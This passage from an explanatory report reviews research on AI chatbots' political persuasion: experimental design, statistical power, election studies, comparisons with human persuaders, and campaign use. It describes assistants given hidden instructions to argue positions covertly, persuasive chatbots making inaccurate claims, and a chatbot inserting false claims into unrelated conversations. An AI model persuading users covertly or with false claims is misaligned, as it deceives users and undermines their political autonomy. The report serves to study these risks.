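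An assessor can also combine the definitions in one report, provided they state which one each verdict uses. For case 5, they might write: "The assistant left out B's housing record, and some users voted for A because they believed B had none. The developer had not tested the assistant's answers about local candidates. We found no evidence that anyone intended to help A."

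## Measuring the effect in experiments

To say that a chatbot changed votes, an assessor needs an estimate of how people would have voted without it. Randomised experiments give the best estimates. Most of those on AI persuasion follow much the same procedure, which Hackenburg and colleagues used in their experiments with UK adults:

1. Participants pass a short writing test, agree to take part and give some facts about themselves.
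2. They rate their agreement with three statements about a political issue, each from 0 to 100, and explain their opinion in their own words.
3. The researchers assign them at random to a treatment group or a control group.
4. The treatment group discusses the issue with a chatbot that has instructions to persuade them, for between two and ten turns. The control group has no persuasive conversation.
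5. Everybody rates the same statements again.
6. The researchers subtract the control group's average final rating from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated effect.

That subtraction doesn't use the first ratings, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average whether or not anyone has measured their opinions beforehand. But the first ratings make the estimate more precise, which can determine whether an experiment to detect a small effect is affordable.

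Control groups often chat with an AI system about an unrelated topic. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how language models influence users' views, the control group talked about travel. Six of the twelve policy topics concerned people's dealings with AI chatbots, and simply using a chatbot might change someone's views on those topics. If the control group hadn't used one, the researchers would have mistaken that change for an effect of discussing the policies.

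### What random assignment rules out

People who choose to open a campaign's chatbot may follow politics more closely than other voters, or already lean towards A. Comparing users with non-users would mix these differences with the chatbot's effect, and random assignment prevents this. It also lets researchers remove the effect of anything that changes both groups equally, such as regression to the mean or a scandal that breaks halfway through the experiment, by subtracting one group's change from the other's. The groups will still differ by chance, but researchers can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

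Random assignment doesn't prevent bias if people leave afterwards for reasons connected with the treatment. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, half supporting A and half supporting B, and the chatbot changes nobody's mind. If 40 of B's supporters get annoyed with the chatbot and quit, 500 of the remaining 960 people in that group support A, or 52.1%. The chatbot seems to have raised A's support by about two percentage points.

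In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and their main results held. Most of the effects were close to ten points, far more than so few dropouts could produce, but a claimed effect of one point would be less secure.

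Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Psychologists call the clues they rely on *demand characteristics*. Random assignment doesn't remove the problem, because only the treatment group has a chatbot trying to persuade it. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. Each participant talked to one of two rival chatbots, so answers meant to please the researchers would have widened the difference between the groups and exaggerated the effect.

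Two findings suggest that this exaggeration is modest. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites research by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the results. That research dates from 2019 and did not involve persuasive chatbots. Lin and colleagues provide better evidence because they varied what their chatbots did. When they told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two groups' candidate preferences fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Participants could presumably still tell which candidate the chatbot favoured, so the gap should have stayed about the same if they had only been obliging the researchers.

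These experiments estimate the effect of having a conversation with a chatbot, which differs from the effect of making one available. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one openly persuasive conversation changed people's opinions, but a chatbot that spent two months waiting for chances to slip in an argument had very little effect.

### How many people it takes to detect one percentage point

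Two groups of voters will differ by chance even if they have identical conversations. The *standard error* is the typical size of these differences. When the vote is evenly split and each group has *n* people, it is the square root of 2 × 0.25 ÷ *n*, or 2.2 percentage points for groups of 1,000. In the earlier example, 510 people voted for A after the political chat and 500 after the chat about cooking. Those data are compatible with the political chat having any effect from a loss of 3.4 points for A to a gain of 5.4.

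Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none (the 5% significance level), and want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is real (80% power). To meet the first condition, they announce an effect only if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would fall short of the bar through bad luck. For 80% of them to clear it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. That gives the number of people needed in each group:

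*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the share who vote for A and *d* is the effect that the researchers want to detect. For one percentage point on an evenly split vote:

*n* = 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0001 = 39,200

The experiment needs 39,200 people in each group, or 78,400 altogether.

Researchers need fewer people if they also ask them how they intend to vote before the conversation. Most people give the same answer before and after, so researchers can adjust for one group starting with more supporters of A. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.19 × 39,200, or about 7,450 people in each group. However, asking beforehand may draw attention to what the researchers are studying or make people reluctant to contradict themselves.

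The same formula gives the smallest effect that an experiment of a given size has an 80% chance of detecting:

| People in each group | Without an earlier measure | With an earlier measure that correlates 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 5,000 | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 39,200 | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |

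A correlation of 0.9 between stated votes before and after the chat is realistic for an election, since Lin and colleagues' regressions imply about 0.9 in Canada and 0.95 in the United States. The American experiment had about 1,150 people in each group and a standard error of 0.67 points for votes for Harris, so it could reliably detect a gap of 1.9 points. The Canadian and Polish experiments could reliably detect only gaps of roughly five to seven points or more, because fewer people took part in each version of the chat and their votes were harder to predict.

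An experiment can detect smaller effects by comparing two chatbots that argue for opposing sides. If each moves people one point toward its side from where a neutral chat would have left them, the groups end up two points apart, and the experiment needs only a quarter as many participants as one comparing a single chatbot with a neutral chat. But researchers can't tell from the gap alone how much each chatbot contributed.

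A typical study has about 1,000 people in each group, so it can't reliably detect an effect on votes much below three points, even with a good measure taken before the experiment. If the true effect were one point, such a study would miss it more than four times in five. Any statistically significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 1.9 points, nearly twice the true effect. A headline that "researchers found no effect on voting" may therefore mean only that the study was too small to detect one reliably.

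"Slightly more likely" might mean one voter in twenty or one in a thousand. An experiment with about 300 people in each group and a good earlier measure could detect the larger effect. Detecting the smaller one would take about 745,000 people in each group with the earlier measure and 3.9 million without it, so no ordinary survey experiment could support or refute that version of the claim.

### Preferences, votes and turnout in three elections

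Lin and colleagues also ran experiments similar to their American one before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In each country, one chatbot argued for one leading candidate and a second chatbot argued for the other, and there was no neutral chat. The table gives the gap between the two groups after the conversation. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were free to use facts.

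| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the whole experiment | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Candidate preference (0 to 100 scale) | 2.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Would vote for the first candidate (percentage points) | Harris, 3.1 | Carney, 8.4 | Trzaskowski, 9.5 |
| Would vote for the second candidate (percentage points) | Trump, 2.2 | Poilievre, 9.8 | Nawrocki, 6.3 |
| Likelihood of voting, first candidate's supporters (0 to 100 scale) | 2.1 | No clear effect | 4.4 |
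| Likelihood of voting, second candidate's supporters (0 to 100 scale) | 2.2 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The effects on preferences and stated votes were similar in size within each country, but turnout followed a different pattern. The chatbots may have mobilised some people in Canada even though the experiment found no clear effect on turnout there. Given its standard errors, the Canadian experiment could reliably detect only a rise of about three points or more, so it would probably have missed one as small as the American rise.

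Feelings towards the parties are another separate quantity. In the American experiment, the chatbots changed how some people said they would vote, but the two groups ended up with practically the same warmth towards Democrats and towards Republicans, with differences of 0.0 and 0.3 points on a 100-point scale. An assessor who measured only warmth would have missed the change in how people said they would vote.

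Opinions were probably less settled in Canada and Poland, where people's preferences before the chat predicted their preferences afterwards much less closely than in the United States. The team also ran an experiment with 501 people in Massachusetts about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, a subject most voters had presumably thought about less than they had about Donald Trump. Among people without extreme views on the measure, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for it ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. Strong opponents who talked to the chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than strong opponents in a control group, though the experiment included only 99 strong opponents, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24. Because the effect can differ between contests, a claim about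 how chatbots affect voters needs to specify the contest.

The American vote figures come from an analysis the team had not planned in advance. Researchers who analyse enough outcomes will find some effects by luck, and a referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* complained that the team had fitted more than 40 models without correcting for this. The published supplement contains a correction, which the American vote result easily survives. The results from Canada and Poland are more persuasive, because the team planned those vote analyses in advance and found larger effects.

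### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 sets of responses. They compared each model with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and measured agreement with statements about policy. The average effect was 9.4 points. Because they also randomised the chatbots' instructions and training, they could estimate how much different changes added:

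| Change to the chatbot | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

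The second model in the table is a *reward model*. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. For a small model that many people could run on a laptop, this raised the effect from about six points to about nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need one of the largest models to persuade people.

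Personalisation added little. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and the reasons for them, and in some experiments their age, education, party and political knowledge as well. No method of using this information added more than one point. A plain instruction to be persuasive worked better than moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views at length.

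The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They also made more checkable claims, about 22 per conversation against an average of under six. Across the eight sets of instructions, those that produced more claims tended to persuade more people, with a correlation of 0.76. With so few sets, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99, and instructions that produce more claims may also change other things. Still, the pattern fits Lin and colleagues' finding that their chatbots were less persuasive when they avoided facts.

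This is some evidence that a large effect need not come from psychological trickery. But it doesn't show that the means were good, because a chatbot can fill a conversation with false claims, and the most persuasive chatbots in these experiments made more inaccurate claims.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

A campaign manager may mainly want to know whether chatbots persuade people better than staff do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several kinds of human persuader in typed conversations about UK policies. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

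| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online survey workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

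The human debaters, who included four world champions, had plenty of help. They chose the policies that everyone argued about, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. They then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasion improved by only one point, which could easily be chance.

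The points in the table are on a scale of agreement, so they don't directly measure how many people changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that 48% of people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and kept its messages to an average of 55 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a plausible range from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and participants said they had learned less and the arguments were weaker.

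So the AI's advantage over these experts probably came from how much it could write and how fast. The researchers changed speed and length together, so this experiment can't show which mattered more. The range around 0.0 also includes small differences in either direction.

The result may simply mean that more arguments give people more reasons to change their minds. But the researchers also raise the possibility that long, rapid messages leave people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and think of objections, much as Barnhill's member of Congress overwhelms her listeners with programmes and acronyms. An assessor would judge a chatbot that gives people reasons differently from one that overwhelms them, and a measurement of the total effect can't separate the two. Part of the effect was still detectable months later, which would be odd if participants had only been humouring the researchers,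 so the experiment is better evidence that the effect was real than that it was benign.

All of these conversations were between strangers and in writing. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but the experiment can't show how they would have compared with the AI if they had talked to people on their doorsteps.

### Opinions and actions

In all the results so far, people only answered questions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Participants who said they were willing to sign had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address,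 agree to receive updates and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step, and compared the results with those of a control group that had talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

The chatbots raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, with 8,000 sets of responses, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. Some participants may have signed to please the researchers, but handing over an email address takes more commitment than moving a slider. The chatbots also led participants in the first experiment to give 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. In the contest with the canvassers, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for the canvassers.

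The chatbots that changed opinions most did not tend to collect the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers tested 15 conditions by combining five models with three kinds of instructions. The chatbots were told to give information about the issue behind the petition, give information about the organisation running it, or follow a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200. For each condition, the researchers estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across these conditions and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, and neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

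The instructions to give information illustrate the mismatch between effects on opinions and effects on signatures. In the first experiment, they raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, nearly three times the 0.07 for the randomly drawn instructions, but the two raised signing by similar amounts, about 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the second experiment, information was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures.

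Correlations based on so few conditions are imprecise. By a standard calculation, the one based on 15 conditions is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the one based on eight with anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which makes any relationship harder to see. Still, the case for a real mismatch doesn't rest on the correlations alone, and it is stronger because the results for the information strategy followed the same pattern in both experiments. The correlations compare conditions, not individuals, so they can't establish that the people who changed their minds were different from the people who signed.

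A further analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues gives a likely explanation. The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effects on signing were concentrated among those who did. The researchers checked whether supporters' opinions had moved less only because they started near the top of the scale, and found that this did not explain the pattern. A chatbot can get people who already agree with a petition to sign it without changing their opinion. Political scientists similarly distinguish between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

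These figures also help separate the effect of a conversation from the effect of a questionable technique. One strategy, commitment escalation, led people from shared values to stated intentions and then to a pledge, much as Daphne leads Gabby in Cohen's example. It raised signing by 20.6 points, compared with 16.2 for the information strategy. So even if commitment escalation is manipulative, using it instead of information would account for only about four of the 20.6 points.

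#### What this means for votes

An assessor can't convert a chatbot's effect on opinions into votes by multiplying it by a fixed number, or safely assume that the chatbot with the larger effect on opinions will win more votes. Suppose one chatbot moves 200 of B's firmest supporters ten points towards A on a 100-point scale, but they all still vote for B. Another changes nobody's opinion but gets 20 of A's supporters to vote instead of staying at home. The first chatbot would rank higher in a study of opinions, although only the second gained A any votes.

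Signing a petition differs from voting, however, because it takes a minute and the page was in front of the participants when the chatbot finished. It is probably more like turning out to vote, which requires people to act on an opinion they already hold, than like choosing between candidates in the polling booth. The mismatch is therefore a stronger reason to doubt opinion-based estimates of turnout than those of vote choice. Lin and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since preferences and stated votes moved by similar amounts in all three countries while turnout intentions did not.

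Even a study that asks about vote choice and turnout separately records only intentions. The petition experiments could measure what people did because signing leaves a record, but a secret ballot prevents anyone from checking how a particular participant voted.

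## From a paid conversation to an election

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Outside an experiment, a chatbot can win a vote only if a voter comes across it, pays attention, accepts its argument, and still holds the new view on polling day after hearing from the other side. Political scientists, following John Zaller's 1992 book on public opinion, distinguish *receiving* a message from *accepting* it. Survey experiments mostly measure acceptance, because the researchers make sure participants receive the message.

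Voters drop out at every step, and the losses multiply. In this made-up example, A's campaign texts a million voters:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The campaign sends a text | 1,000,000 voters |
| 1% of them have a conversation with the chatbot | 10,000 voters |
| 10% of those switch to A | 1,000 voters |
| 40% of those still support A on polling day | 400 voters |
| B's chatbot wins 300 votes in the same way | A's net gain is 100 votes |

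If the ten-point laboratory effect held for everyone the campaign texted, we would expect 100,000 votes. The 1% and the 40% are close to figures from real campaigns and experiments, but the 300 is a guess.

### Who has the conversation

A growing number of campaigns in the 2026 US midterms used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots, loaded with campaign-approved material, that can hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns use them to record what voters care about and sometimes to try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them even though he called himself "personally pretty against AI".

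Few people who get such a text end up in a conversation. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election, a political action committee hired the company Convos to message more than a million voters. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, the texts led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or roughly one for every hundred voters. The committee's candidate, Chris Taylor, won by a large margin, but that isn't evidence that the texts worked.

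Other signs of AI use in campaigns are even harder to interpret. According to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), the Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, but a campaign can use a subscription to draft emails. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business said AI would be revolutionary, while others said political texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

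Voters also start political conversations themselves, with assistants they already use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. The last figure is rough because it represents only about 25 conversations.

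These are shares of conversations, and the share of *people* who discuss an election with an assistant could be much larger. At the September rate, people who have ten conversations a week for eight weeks (80 in all) would average 0.4 conversations each about elections or voting, so as many as four in ten of them might have at least one. Fewer than one in a hundred of them would ask for a voting recommendation.

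*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by the newsletter Free Systems, found that politics was the main subject of about 0.5% of US conversations in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. Political use rises when an election is near. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later.

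Election-related use rose much more around the general election. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. Those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. These figures cover only Claude, and people may use other assistants differently.

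### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

The assistant with secret instructions in case 3 has an advantage over a campaign's chatbot because people already talk to it every day. The political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how much this advantage matters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant, with web search, voice and other features of commercial assistants, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the assistant and were paid for tasks such as planning a trip.

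The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks, from early August to late September 2026:

- *Stealth* (1,422 people): the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- *Control* (1,106 people): the assistant had no such instruction.
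- *Single conversation* (632 people): the assistant had no such instruction either, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

In the final survey, the first two groups chatted about their impressions of autumn instead. Everyone could earn $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations with the assistant. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter it.

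| Outcome (with 95% interval) | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The single conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks. The stealth effect passed the researchers' planned test, which was only for movement in the intended direction, but its interval just touches zero.

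The figures in percentage points come from an analysis the researchers added later. They treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a yes vote in an imaginary referendum, and a neutral answer as a no. With a standard error of 1.36 points, this comparison could reliably detect only a stealth effect of about 3.8 points or more. It therefore rules out an effect near 21 points, but can't show whether the assistant moved support by one point, by three or not at all.

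#### Why the effect was small

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation where the assistant mentioned basic income. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested topics of conversation, to create more opportunities for the subject to come up. By the end, 40% of the stealth group had still never encountered it, and the assistant had raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

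Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assistant argue its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51, much as the persuasion rate divides by the difference in exposure, gives an estimated effect of 0.068 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.14) on those who heard the argument because of their assignment. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The calculation assumes that the secret instruction affected people only through conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side.

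The most likely explanation for the rest is that passing remarks persuade people only weakly. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation in the stealth group, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. More remarks didn't seem to help. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

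An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to defend social media's effects on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided instruction moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the stealth effect on basic income. A hidden instruction can evidently work when people are already discussing the subject, but the two tests differed in topic as well as in how the topic came up.

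#### What users noticed

The stealth group rated the assistant slightly higher than the control group did for trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and for being biased (by 0.12). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company whose assistant argued more forcefully would risk driving users away. The evidence is fairly weak, because the stealth group trusted the assistant about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. But people noticed the attempt to persuade them far more in the overt conversation, which they rated 1.55 standard deviations higher on this measure than the chat about autumn.

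Suspicion can weaken persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning given to randomly chosen participants before they talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by about 46%, with a plausible range from 33% to 58%. Participants in the stealth experiment had also learned, when they agreed to take part, that they might encounter persuasive content. A company that secretly changed its assistant would give users no such notice, so the effect might be larger.

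Velez and colleagues list other limitations, which point in both directions. The payments and the added news story probably created more openings than ordinary use would, and opinions about a candidate in a prominent race should be harder to move than opinions about basic income. But the instruction was deliberately restrained, the researchers did no extra training to make the models persuasive, and participants had known the assistant for only a month. The sample was also more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in those states. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the effect was so small, and nobody knows how long it lasted.

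### What remains on polling day

Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a Claude model that argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after the conversation, and was about five points higher than in the comparison group five weeks later. How durable an effect seems can depend on the choice of question, since 57% of the effect remained on an average of three related questions.

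The effects of persuasion without AI also fade. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case had about the same effect as the chatbot, both immediately and five weeks later. In the social media test, the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Some effects last longer, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories.

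A campaign can limit how much the effect fades by holding its conversations in the final week, as long as its voters haven't already voted by post. Fading is more of a problem for a slow effort that depends on many small effects adding up. Seven weekly surveys during the stealth experiment showed no sign of effects adding up.

### Earlier evidence from campaigns

Political scientists had good reason to expect disappointing results outside the laboratory. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on contact such as canvassing, phone calls and post. The average effect on which candidate people chose was zero. Effects appeared when campaigns contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured the result immediately, but these effects faded before polling day.

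In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported from 59 randomised experiments that campaign advertisements had small effects, regardless of the message, the sender or the audience. Velez and colleagues compare their stealth effect, 0.05 points on a five-point scale, to the effect of those advertisements on how favourably people viewed a candidate.

Given these results, we shouldn't assume that a ten-point laboratory effect would be as large in a general election, where voters know the parties and hear from both sides. The results can't establish what AI will do, because a leaflet doesn't answer questions and few canvassers could match the chatbots that out-argued elite debaters. But AI would face the same voters, and better arguments don't make people more willing to listen.

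### The cost of a persuaded voter

Campaigns have limited budgets, so one way to combine exposure with persuasion is to ask how much it costs to change one person's mind. Chen and colleagues estimated $48 to $74 for chatbots and $100 for video advertisements. (The version published in 2026 gives $48 to $75, as Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports.)

To find out what a conversation costs, the researchers recruited people in three ways:

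- They spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, which led to 55 conversations. With computing costs, each came to $3.68.
- They offered people a dollar to take part, which reduced the cost to $2.64.
- They calculated that hiring participants through the survey company Prolific would cost $2.39 per conversation.

They then assumed that each conversation would raise support by five percentage points, the effect their experiment found after five weeks. One person in 20 would change sides, so persuading one person would cost 20 times as much as one conversation, or $74, $53 and $48.

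For advertisements, Chen and colleagues used a price of $50 per thousand YouTube views, or five cents each. The video had also raised support by five points after five weeks, but participants had been told to pay careful attention to it. The researchers therefore asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. They used 1%, which gives one persuaded person for every 2,000 views, or $100 per person persuaded.

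They made no such reduction for the chatbot, and acknowledge that this could overstate its effect. Their transcripts showed that people hired through Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people who came from the Meta advertisements. The assumptions matter more than anything the researchers measured:

| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Cost per person, video advertisement | Cost per person, chatbot |
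|---|---|---|
| 1% for the advertisement, 100% for the chatbot (Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for the advertisement, 100% for the chatbot | $7 | $48 to $74 |
| 14% for both | $7 | $343 to $529 |

With the experts' median answer, advertisements are much cheaper than chatbots. The third row probably underrates the chatbot, because someone who chooses to type replies is more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. But the estimates give no firm reason to think that chatbots are cheaper. The researchers also call these figures costs per vote, but they are costs per supporter of an immigration policy, and someone who changes their mind about tuition fees may still vote the same way.

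Chatbots were also hard to use on a large scale. The paid advertisement on Meta reached 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages. That is 0.9%, close to the rate in Wisconsin. If the researchers had shown the ad to 130 million American adults with the same success, they would have persuaded about 57,000. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, of whom the chatbots would have persuaded about 5,500.

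Part of this comparison is out of date. Chen and colleagues used two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, which were about as persuasive as advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Doubling the effect of a conversation would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but the campaign would still have to find people willing to talk.

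### Do laboratory studies overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues think the effects measured in paid conversations would probably be smaller in an election, because people rarely have persuasive conversations with chatbots in ordinary use. The people who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change. A company that tried to make up for this by having its assistant argue more often or more forcefully would be easier to catch, because outsiders can ask the assistant the same questions every week and see whether its answers shift.

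For chatbots run by campaigns, the evidence supports this view fairly well. About one person in a hundred accepts the invitation, most of the effect on opinion can disappear within weeks, and opposing campaigns can buy the same technology. But much of the evidence comes from teams that share members. Kalla, for example, worked on the stealth experiment, both studies by Chen and colleagues, and the review of field experiments. Nobody has published a randomised trial of the 2026 texting campaigns either.

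The risk from popular assistants is harder to dismiss, because voters themselves raise the subject during an election. The stealth experiment took place mostly before the campaign's final weeks, and only about 0.7% of conversations on its platform concerned the midterms. On Election Day, the share of Claude conversations about elections or voting was seven times that. An assistant with a hidden preference would then have many chances to express it in full answers instead of passing remarks, and any effect would have only hours to fade before people voted.

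Voters may also be easiest to influence in the contests where they most often ask for help. Someone who asks about a judicial race has probably heard little about the candidates. They may never hear the other side, because a rival campaign can't reply in a private conversation with an assistant the way it can answer another campaign's text message with its own.

The number of users matters too. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. If an assistant had ten million users who vote and changed the choice of one in a thousand, it would change 10,000 votes. Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as those they found could matter in a close election. Anthropic put the share of conversations about elections at under 1% in 2024 as well, so the share has not clearly grown, but more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms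 than during any earlier US election.

A company could also go further than a one-sentence aside by training a model to be persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, or by steering its searches towards favourable sources. People tend to notice crude attempts, as they soon did in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A slight bias in answers about a county judge would be much harder to spot.

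We can't estimate from the stealth experiment how many votes such a tilt would change, because its assistant had to bring up a subject that users had seldom raised. Potter and colleagues came closer when they had voters discuss Biden and Trump with models that leaned towards Biden, but the researchers chose the subject, and both candidates were already famous. A better test would randomly vary the tilt in an assistant that people were using to research their own ballots. Running it in a real election could change the result. Researchers could avoid that risk by debriefing everyone before the vote, as Lin and colleagues did, but then they couldn't observe how people would have voted without the debriefing.

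## Measuring how manipulative the means were

Researchers have to examine the conversations, or question the people who had them, to find out whether a chatbot won votes with good reasons, a false story about B or a guilt trip. Each method fits some accounts of manipulation better than others.

| Measure | What it fits best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count manipulative cues in the messages | Pressure, and some trickery | A calm lie |
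| Check the chatbot's claims for accuracy | Trickery | A misleading selection of true facts |
| Find out whether people noticed the influence | Hidden influence | An open guilt trip |
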